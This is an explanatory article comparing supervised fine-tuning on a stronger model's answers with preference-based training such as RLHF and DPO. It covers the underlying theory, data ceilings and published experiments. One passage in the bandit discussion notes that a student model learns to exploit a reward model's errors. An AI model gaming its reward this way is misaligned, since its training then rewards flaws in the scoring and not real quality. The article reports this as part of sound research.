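# Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers compared with preference-based alignment, and when a student can exceed its data

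## Training on a stronger model's answers and training on its preferences

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains this base model to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a set of norms. Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, or judgements about answers, and at first people supplied both. Many developers now get them from another language model, usually a more capable one.

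A stronger model can help train a weaker one in two ways. The stronger model, or *teacher*, can write an answer to each training prompt, and the weaker model, or *student*, learns to reproduce those answers. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the second method, the student or another model writes two answers to each prompt, and the stronger model, now the *critic*, marks the better one. The student then learns to favour the kind of answer the critic picks. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), after the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the answers. The same model can be both teacher and critic.

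A stronger model can help train a student by writing answers or by judging them. Asking people for judgements makes sense because comparing two answers takes less effort than writing a good one. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that this reason is weaker for language models, because a critic has to process two full answers, which can take more computation than writing one. The paper found that students did as well or better when OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answers than when it judged them, which started a debate that is still open. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model writes questions, answers them and grades the answers, and tests a stronger model in each role separately. Using the stronger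 model as the grader changed little. Using its answers made the student worse under a preference-based method, but slightly better than the original pipeline under SFT.

### What imitation converges to

Write $p_T(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the student, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$. SFT minimizes

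$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the teacher's answers to them. The loss is low when the student assigns high probability to what the teacher wrote. Models write one token at a time, so $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, and in practice the student practises predicting each token of the teacher's answer from the tokens before it.

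The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With the teacher first,

$$\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[\log \frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - H(p_T),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $H(p_T)$ is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how much its answers vary. Nothing the student does can change $H(p_T)$, so any reduction in the SFT loss is an equal reduction in the divergence from teacher to student. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, use the same step to derive SFT from distillation, the practice of training a student to match a teacher's output probabilities.

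This version, with the teacher first, is the *forward* KL. The *reverse* KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_T)$, averages over the student's answers instead, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a teacher answers a prompt with A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. A student that always gives B has an infinite forward KL, because it assigns zero probability to answers that the teacher does give. Its reverse KL is only $\log(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$, because the teacher often gives B too. Forward KL is therefore called mode-covering, since the student must give some probability to every answer the teacher gives, and reverse KL is called mode-seeking.

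The best possible SFT student is therefore a copy of the teacher, including the 20% of the time that the teacher gives C. But Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, assume that the student's model class can express the data distribution, and expect the divergence to approach zero only as data, compute and capacity grow. With little data, the gap can be large. If a teacher gives some excellent answer 1% of the time, a sample of 50 answers will miss it about 60% of the time, and a student that fits such a sample exactly will never produce it.

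A student can also exceed its teacher during training, even if the teacher bounds it in the limit. In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues distilled a teacher that solved 68.9% of a set of simulated household tasks, and the student's success rate rose to 82.8% before falling to 73.7%.

### What preferences converge to

A critic's output is a set $\mathcal{D}_p$ of *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). To learn from them, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the critic picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

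$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The critic picks the better answer 57% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.3, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the difference.

Standard RLHF has two steps from here. It first fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that outputs a score, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. Then it looks for the student that solves

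$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the student as it stood after an initial round of SFT, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Without the penalty, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best student would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. With the penalty, the optimum has a closed form:

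$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The student ends up with its own starting distribution, reweighted towards answers with a high reward. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference as prior and the reward as evidence. An answer with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

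Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gets rid of the separate reward model. The derivation solves the closed form for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of the student's probability to the reference model's. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

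$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}_p}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The student's implicit reward for an answer is the log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$. Training pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

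DPO and RLHF share an optimum in theory, but the DPO loss constrains the student less. It depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the student becomes less likely to give either answer, and the freed probability can go to answers that appear in no pair. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that when the pairs cover only part of the possible answers, a DPO student can be infinitely far from the reference in reverse KL. RLHF prevents this by sampling answers from the student and applying the KL penalty to them.

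SFT therefore moves the student towards the teacher's distribution, whatever distribution the student started with. Preference training instead shifts the student's starting distribution towards responses the critic rates higher.

### Where the answers come from, and what they cover

*On-policy* data are answers that the student produces during training. *Off-policy* data come from anywhere else, such as a teacher, a person or an old copy of the student. SFT on a teacher's answers is off-policy, while the reinforcement learning step of RLHF is on-policy. DPO usually works from a fixed set of answer pairs. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, both answers in a pair come from the reference model, so the data match the student when training starts but match it less well as it changes.

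*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) treats the source of the answers and the direction of the KL as separate decisions, although people often associate on-policy data with reverse KL and off-policy data with forward KL. The source determines which partial answers the student practises on, and the direction determines how to compare the student with the teacher at each one. All four combinations are possible in distillation as long as the teacher's token probabilities are available.

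Two kinds of coverage matter in this comparison. *Prompt coverage* is how much of the range of tasks the student will face appears in the training prompts. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured something close to it. They used the model's internal state to turn every example in a dataset into a vector, grouped the vectors into clusters, and computed how much a chosen subset's distribution over the clusters differed from the full dataset's. Across two models and three question-answering datasets, subsets that differed more tended to give lower accuracy after fine-tuning (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Subsets of the hardest examples covered the data worse than random subsets did. Because the measure compares subsets with the full dataset, it cannot detect tasks that the dataset itself leaves out. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient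 Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a reason to expect the link between coverage and accuracy: a new kind of prompt can add information about the task, whereas repeating the same prompt and answer adds none.

*Response coverage* concerns the answers to a single prompt: do good ones turn up with reasonable frequency? Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it for a model $\pi$ as

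$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of best answers to prompt $x$. This is the number of attempts that the model needs, on average, before it gives one of them, so a lower number means better coverage. If A is the best of the teacher's three answers above, the teacher's figure for that prompt is $1/0.2 = 5$. The same idea applies to a training set if one replaces the model's probabilities with the frequencies of answers in the data.

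A dataset can have one kind of coverage without the other. A thousand answers to each of ten prompts may include excellent responses but leave out most tasks, while one answer to each of ten thousand prompts may cover most tasks but lack excellent responses.

### Three meanings of "data ceiling"

People often say that a student trained by imitation can do no better than its data. This could mean at least three things, which the three-answer teacher helps to separate. Suppose that answers A, B and C have qualities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, and that the student has copied the teacher perfectly.

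| | Quality | Exact imitation | Always the commonest answer | Reweighted by exp(quality/0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 20% | 0% | 59% |
| B | 0.7 | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| C | 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 1% |
| Average quality | | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The *average ceiling* is the 0.66 that exact imitation achieves. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a student that perfectly imitates an equal mixture of experts never beats the best of them on average.

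The *consensus ceiling*, 0.70 here, is the quality of the teacher's most common answer. A student can reach it without any information about quality by sampling at low temperature (a setting that concentrates probability on the most likely tokens). This removes errors that are rare or scattered. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both models played at around 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data. But low temperature makes the student's answers worse when the teacher's most common answer is a bad one. If the teacher gave C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, its average would be 0.46 and its most common answer would score 0.2.

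Reweighting does better because it uses information about quality, which a critic can provide. The last column shows the RLHF optimum with the teacher's distribution as reference, quality as reward and $\beta = 0.2$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the average would be 0.998. It can never exceed 1.0, the quality of A, because A is the best answer in the starting distribution. This limit is the *support ceiling*. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) proves, for a related problem in control, that shifting probability towards higher-value actions cannot lower the expected value and cannot introduce an action that the reference policy never takes.

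SFT can also exceed the teacher's average if someone selects the data. Sampling five answers per prompt from the teacher and fine-tuning on the best one would give an average of about 0.90. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse a version in which a model scores its own samples. They stress that this creates no new information and only makes good answers already in the model easier to reach.

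None of these procedures can produce an answer better than A. The support ceiling is less strict in a real language model, because nearly every string of tokens has some tiny probability. But if an answer D had quality 1.2 and a probability of one in a billion, the reweighting in the table would raise that probability to only about eight in a billion, and the model would still almost never produce it. Response coverage is therefore the more useful quantity in practice. The ceiling also applies to each prompt separately and assumes exact optimization. A real student generalizes across prompts, so it may answer one prompt better than its teacher because of what it learned from other prompts.

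The last column also assumes, generously, that the student has already copied the teacher. Suppose it starts out giving A 1% of the time, B 19% and C 80%, for an average of 0.30. The same reweighting with a perfect critic raises that average to 0.64, which is more than double but still just below the 0.66 it would get by copying the teacher with no critic. If the student starts out better, or if $\beta$ is lower and the reward model is good enough to support that, reweighting beats copying. Whether a strong model should write answers or judge them therefore depends on how good its answers are, how accurate its judgements are, and what the student could already do.

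### Explanations to be tested

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the experimental results, and more than one could be true. According to Sharma and colleagues, preference training looks good when the critic is a stronger model than the teacher, because the student then learns from the stronger model only in the preference stage. If so, the advantage should shrink when the same model is both teacher and critic. They also suggest that the student's samples may contain too few good answers for a critic to reward, in which case better samples should help even with the same critic.

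Another explanation is that the synthetic data lack diversity. A single teacher may repeat the same style and mistakes, so answers from several teachers, or a wider range of prompts, should improve the student. A third possibility is that the student itself limits the result. A small model may be unable to represent what a strong teacher does, or may gain little from preferences because of its pre-training. If so, changing the student while keeping the data fixed should change the result.

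If there is a data ceiling, imitation should stop improving at a level set by the answers in the training data, though the three versions of this idea differ on what that level is. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) propose in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, on many tasks, learning to judge answers is easier than learning to write good ones. If so, training a reward model and then searching for answers it scores highly should help most where checking an answer is much simpler than producing one.

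## GPT-4 as author of answers and as judge of answers

In 2023, many open chat models learned from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 had written most of the answers in the popular SFT datasets, and the newer, stronger GPT-4 judged the preference pairs. For example, *Zephyr* (2023) describes how Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model with seven billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. For the preference stage, they took 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of models such as Claude, Falcon and Llama. GPT-4 scored all four answers. The top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. They then trained the fine-tuned model on these pairs with DPO.

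Two benchmarks measured the result, both with GPT-4 as the judge. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the student's answers from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the student's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the student wins.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
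| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-scoring answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (Zephyr-7B) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

One pass of DPO barely changed the AlpacaEval score, which has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Three passes raised the AlpacaEval score by 5 points and the MT-Bench score by 0.7, so GPT-4's judgements helped. DPO without SFT failed badly, partly because the student never learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate turns.

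In the third row, imitating the answers that GPT-4 rated highest made the student worse. Those answers came from a mixture of models, and Tunstall and colleagues didn't train a version in which GPT-4 wrote the answers itself. The row therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4's judgements mattered more than its answers would have.

### Letting GPT-4 write the answers

Sharma and colleagues ran that comparison in a February 2024 preprint, which later appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Both methods used the same prompts, about 46,000 single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT that already included GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude generated new answers to these prompts. The students were base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

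The first method trained the student with SFT on a teacher's answers to all the prompts. The second used only 10% of the prompts, about 4,600, for SFT and the other 90% for preference pairs for DPO. That 10% seemed to be enough for SFT because, in a separate test, Llama 7B gained little from SFT beyond the first 10% of the prompts.

Each pair set one answer from the teacher against one from the student after SFT. Normally both answers would come from the student, but Sharma and colleagues used mixed pairs because they found that these produced better students, and they wanted to give preference training a favourable test. They also used the critic, GPT-4, as the AlpacaEval judge, with the same instructions. GPT-4 therefore judged students that had been trained on its own preferences, which one would expect to favour preference training.

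When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most students, the same kind of gain as Zephyr's. Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But SFT alone on the critic's own answers matched or beat the two-stage method for every base model, with either critic. When the critic was also the teacher in the two-stage method, its feedback added little or nothing after SFT. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B did worse than it did with SFT alone on all of Claude's answers.

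Most of the paper's win rates appear only in charts, but it gives enough figures to reconstruct those for Mistral 7B. After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and DPO on GPT-4's judgements, Mistral won 71.1% of comparisons. DPO added 14.4 of those points, so the win rate after SFT alone was about 57%. Sharma and colleagues put the advantage of SFT on GPT-4's answers at about 20 points, but the baseline could be either that 57% or a slightly better student in a side experiment. Either way, SFT on GPT-4's answers would have brought Mistral to between 77% and 80%, which is 6 to 9 points higher than with GPT-4 as the judge.

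They conclude that earlier gains from AI feedback came almost entirely from the gap between a weaker teacher and a stronger critic.

The comparison between GPT-4 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic is somewhat uneven, though. As a teacher, GPT-4 wrote a full answer to each of 46,000 prompts, while as a critic it only chose between two answers for each of about 41,000 prompts, which provides at most one bit of information per prompt. The answers it chose between were also no better than what GPT-3.5 or a small student had written, so it could only pick the better of two mediocre answers. I would therefore have been more surprised if judging had worked better.

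The test with GPT-4 in both roles is fairer because every pair included a GPT-4 answer. But the other answer came from a much weaker student, so GPT-4 presumably preferred its own most of the time. If so, DPO mostly trained the student to favour GPT-4's answers over weaker ones. That is another way of imitating GPT-4, so it's not surprising that it added little to SFT on GPT-4's answers. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4's judgements would help if both answers in a pair were good.

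The tuning also slightly favoured SFT. Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT, but used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ (0.05) for DPO on all models.

Another comparison suggests that the choice of SFT data matters at least as much as whether GPT-4 writes answers or judges them. Mistral 7B reached about 57% on AlpacaEval after SFT on 4,600 ShareGPT answers, and 85.7% in the Zephyr experiments after SFT on 200,000 dialogues. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in both cases. The 29-point difference is twice what Sharma and colleagues gained from GPT-4's feedback, and more than they gained by changing the teacher. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have instructed the judge differently, and because Sharma's group cut every training example to 512 tokens while Tunstall's trained on sequences of 2,048.

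In the results that Tunstall and colleagues list, GPT-3.5 scores 89% on AlpacaEval and GPT-4 scores 95%. If those figures carry over to the ShareGPT experiments, Mistral stayed far below the ceiling set by its teacher's average score, whichever teacher it had. A better teacher raised Mistral's score, but something other than the teacher's quality kept it below that ceiling, possibly the number or variety of prompts, the length limit or Mistral's own capacity. More ShareGPT prompts did little for Llama 7B, but later studies that vary the size of the dataset give more mixed results.

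### How much depends on the student

Llama 7B's weak response to feedback might have come from answers too poor to make useful preference pairs, or from the model's own limited ability to learn from preferences. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on pairs built from Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral on pairs built from Llama's. The win rates were as follows, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

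| Student | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the student shifts the result by 23.5 points in both columns, while changing the pairs shifts it by only 2.6 points in both rows, which could be noise. Sharma and colleagues infer that the result of preference training may depend more on the base model than on whose answers the critic compares. DPO in effect trains the student to classify answers as better or worse, and they suggest that this improves its writing only if pre-training has given it suitable internal representations. For the same reason, they speculate that all the base models of the time may have had little to gain from preference training after SFT on GPT-4's answers.

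The table overstates the case because it shows the students' final scores rather than their gains. Before DPO, Mistral was already at about 57% and Llama can't have been much above 45%, so at least about half of the 23.5-point gap already existed. Mistral gained about 14 points from its own pairs and about 12 from Llama's, while Llama gained little from either. This is decent evidence that Llama's answers were not the main problem.

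This result is weaker evidence that answer quality never matters, because the swap changed only half of the data. Under the mixed scheme, one answer in each pair came from GPT-3.5 whichever student supplied the other. Comparing only two models also can't show which property of a base model makes it responsive, though size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Mistral 7B and Llama 7B are the same size.

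### Why imitation wins in an example with 100 answers

Sharma and colleagues also built a toy example to show how imitation can beat preference training even with a perfect critic. It is a *bandit* problem, in which a model repeatedly picks one action from a fixed list and each action has a reward. The 100 actions in this example stand for possible answers to a single prompt, numbered from worst to best. The teacher's choices centre around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th.

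For SFT, the student imitates 500,000 actions drawn from the teacher. Preference training uses 500,000 pairs of actions drawn from the student's own distribution, and the action with the higher true reward in each pair is labeled as better. A reward model is trained on these labels, and the final student is computed from the closed-form solution for RLHF, with the student's starting distribution as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$. Preference training improves the student, but imitation gives a higher average reward.

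A simplified version shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that the student's starting distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that reward rises by a constant $g$ from each action to the next. The closed form multiplies this curve by an exponential, which gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean at

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{s^2 g}{\beta}.$$

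If $\mu = 40$, $s = 10$, and reward rises from 0 to 2.5 over the 100 actions, then $g = 0.025$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new mean is $40 + 100 \times 0.25 = 65$. The student has risen 25 places but is still 15 places below a copy of the teacher.

Preference training would do better if the student started above 55, or if its answers varied more, with a standard deviation above about 12.6. In theory, a $\beta$ below about 0.06 would also be enough. But the reward model has to learn from the student's own answers. Among the million actions in 500,000 pairs, a student with these numbers would draw only a few dozen above 80 and probably none above 90. With a low $\beta$, about half of the student's answers would fall in a range where the reward model's scores are mostly guesses. Sharma and colleagues say the practical obstacle to lowering $\beta$ is that the student learns to exploit the reward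 model's errors.

Repeating the process avoids much of this problem. After one round, with the mean at 65, about 7% of the student's actions lie above 80, so a new set of pairs would include tens of thousands of them. A second round that used the improved student as its reference would move the mean to about 87, well past the teacher. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses methods like this that collect new pairs from the updated student in each round, and derives how large each batch must be for them to work well, given the student's response coverage. The bandit example shows only that a single round of feedback on a weak student's answers can do worse than imitation.

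Sharma and colleagues note that one terrible answer can lower an average reward a lot, but can lose at most one comparison in a win rate. The SFT student in the bandit has a wider spread of answers than the preference-trained one. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, so its scores are fairly insensitive to the occasional bad answers that imitation may leave in place.

The bandit also matches the chat experiments only partly. Both actions in each bandit pair come from the student, whereas every chat pair included a teacher's answer. When GPT-4 both wrote the teacher's answers and judged the pairs, feedback still added little despite plenty of excellent answers to reinforce, so a shortage of good answers can't explain the small gain.

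*Better than Your Teacher* (2024) offers evidence for a different explanation. In its experiments, a student agent carries out household tasks in a text simulation, and a teacher with extra information about the task corrects its steps. The student can imitate the corrections through SFT or learn from them through preference training. On one set of tasks, DPO raised the student's success rate from 68.6% to 74.3%, while SFT instead raised it to 96.4%. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference to DPO.

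The proposed reason is that SFT treats the corrected step as better than every alternative, while the DPO loss can fall without the correction becoming likely. A test with KTO, a preference method that doesn't need pairs, supports this. With the weight on undesirable examples set to zero, which makes KTO behave much like SFT, the student succeeded 87.1% of the time. So even when the data contain good answers, DPO may learn less from them than SFT does.

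### The judge, the algorithm and the age of the models

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 graded students that had learned to write like GPT-4, which weakens the chat results. The simulated household tasks help address this because the agent either completes the task or doesn't, and SFT still won by a wide margin there.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of relationship can bias a judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. For each pair of students, the two models that had taught them then judged whose answers were better. With Mistral 7B as the student on AlpacaEval 2.0, the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini was 18.4%. If the two students were evenly matched, each judge would have given its own student about 59% of the wins. Between GPT-4o and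 Llama 3.3, the bias was only 1.4%. Gemini was one of the judges in every case with a large bias, so it's unclear how much of the bias comes from GPT-4o.

If GPT-4 favoured its own students to a similar degree, this could account for most or all of Mistral's 6 to 9 point lead under SFT, and the two methods would be roughly level. The results with Claude don't settle this, because Claude also judged the students that had imitated it. But preference training also benefited from the shared judge. The claim that SFT on a strong model's answers does about as well as feedback from that model looks safer than the claim that it does better.

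Answer length may also have affected the scores. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the instructions for the experiment's code, which specify the original AlpacaEval. Scores in that version depend much more on answer length than scores in version 2. Some of the differences between students could therefore reflect longer answers rather than better ones, for gains from both feedback and imitation.

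The preprint used only DPO on a fixed set of pairs. For the NeurIPS version, Sharma and colleagues added a test with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an online reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new answers from the student throughout training. On Mistral 7B, the best of five PPO settings scored 3.4 points above SFT, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back, because it allowed them to train only a small set of added weights. The reward model may also have been a poor fit. Its preferences matched GPT-4's on 84% of held-out pairs, but those pairs compared GPT-3.5's answers with the student's, and in PPO it had to rank the student's own answers against each other.

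This one test is thus weak evidence against online methods. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that students trained offline were better at classifying answers than students trained online, but wrote worse answers. If DPO struggles to turn good classification into good writing, an offline experiment would underestimate how much a critic can contribute. Later work on online training tests this much more thoroughly.

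If the explanation based on a gap between teacher and critic is right, a critic no stronger than the models that supplied the student's data should add little. Two results complicate this prediction. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports that AI feedback improved on SFT even when the critic was the same size as the student. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) compared critics based on models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the resulting students were nearly equally good. These small critics could be more effective than GPT-4, but they were specialized for the task, while GPT-4 was only prompted.

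Feedback can help whenever the critic can recognize answers better than those the student usually gives, so the critic probably doesn't need to be larger or more capable overall. A small model may be able to do this on a narrow task. Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI feedback for a similar reason: people often recognize better answers than they would take the trouble to write, so human preferences may add something that human-written answers lack.

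All of these student and critic models are also old by now. Stronger teachers should favour imitation, while stronger students should favour feedback because more of the students' own answers will be worth reinforcing. In the simplified bandit, the better method depends on the distance between teacher and student. With a standard deviation of 10 and $\beta = 0.1$, one round of feedback beats imitation if the teacher is less than 25 places ahead of the student.

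## How the comparison changes with the number of examples

Apart from one SFT test on Llama 7B, the chat experiments above compared imitation with feedback at a single dataset size, so they don't show whether the better method depends on how much data a developer has. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) varied the amounts of SFT and preference data together. In its setup, a developer has the budget for a fixed number of examples and must decide how many should be answers for SFT and how many preference pairs.

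### Dividing a fixed budget

The study covers more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. For each budget, 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples were used for SFT, and the rest were used for DPO. When a run included both, SFT was done first. The main students were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each run trained a student for one of four tasks.

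| Task | Answers for SFT | Preference pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit users' summaries of their own posts | People's choices between two summaries | Win rate against a reference, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | The top-rated answer to each prompt | The top-rated and bottom-rated answers to each prompt | Win rate against a reference, judged by GPT-4o |
| Instruction following | Synthetic answers | Synthetic pairs | Accuracy on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check |
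| Grade school mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions | A small model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on the GSM8K test |

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the number of examples grew, the best mix contained a larger share of preference pairs, often about three for every SFT answer. Replacing DPO with KTO gave a similar pattern. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did as well as 20,000 with a 75% share.

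This doesn't prove that training on a pair helps more than training on an answer, because the larger set had more of both. It had 15,000 answers and 5,000 pairs, while the smaller one had 1,250 answers and 3,750 pairs. The extra answers either added nothing or cancelled out the benefit of the extra pairs. In mathematics, one likely reason is that GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so 15,000 answers would cover each problem about twice and add little prompt coverage.

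The match may also be less impressive than it sounds, because learning curves flatten. If doubling the data adds only two points to the score, a split that is four points better will match four times as much data. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the split matters, using the same four tasks, largely the same data and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. For students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the splits that scored within 10% of the best score on most tasks spanned 55% to 75% of the range from no SFT to SFT only. The gap in score between splits narrowed further as the budget grew.

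So a developer with several thousand examples can get the split somewhat wrong and lose little. The split still matters to anyone who cares about the last few percent. In three settings that Wang and colleagues checked, an even split came within 5% of the best score only 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. In some cases, different splits also score similarly only because training hardly helps, which makes every split look near-optimal. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before any training and only about 2.3 after it.

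The finding that SFT wins below 1,000 examples is less certain. Wang and colleagues found that scores were noisy below 5,000 examples and that the ranking of the splits fluctuated, so they left these budgets out of their main analysis. The training settings may also have favoured SFT. Raghavendra and colleagues made two passes over the data in batches of 16, so a budget of 100 examples gave only about 12 updates, and DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. That rate is normal for DPO, but 12 small updates can hardly change a student, however informative the pairs are. The result is good evidence of what happens with standard settings, but weaker evidence of how much a student could learn from 100 pairs.

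The difference between the tasks also fits the proposed gap between teacher and critic. In mathematics, GPT-4o both wrote the SFT answers and scored the candidates for the pairs, and even the best split beat SFT only modestly. In summarization, the SFT answers came from ordinary Reddit users. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 42,000 Reddit summaries and then on about 73,000 preference pairs. Judged by GPT-4o, the student's summaries beat the reference summaries 35.6% of the time after SFT and 91.2% of the time after DPO. A model that imitated the Reddit users perfectly would win about half of such comparisons, so training on the pairs took the student well past the average quality of its SFT data.

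### The cold-start problem

Budgets with no SFT usually gave poor results. Base models improved steadily with more SFT data on every task and at every model size, but DPO on a base model did little or nothing for the smaller students. With DPO alone, Llama 3.1 8B eventually improved at summarization and instruction following, but only modestly in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call the weak results of DPO without SFT the *cold-start problem*.

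In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with a total of 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were set aside for SFT. Using under 10% of the examples for SFT improved performance on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 15% to 20%. In instruction following, the benefit grew more gradually with the amount of SFT.

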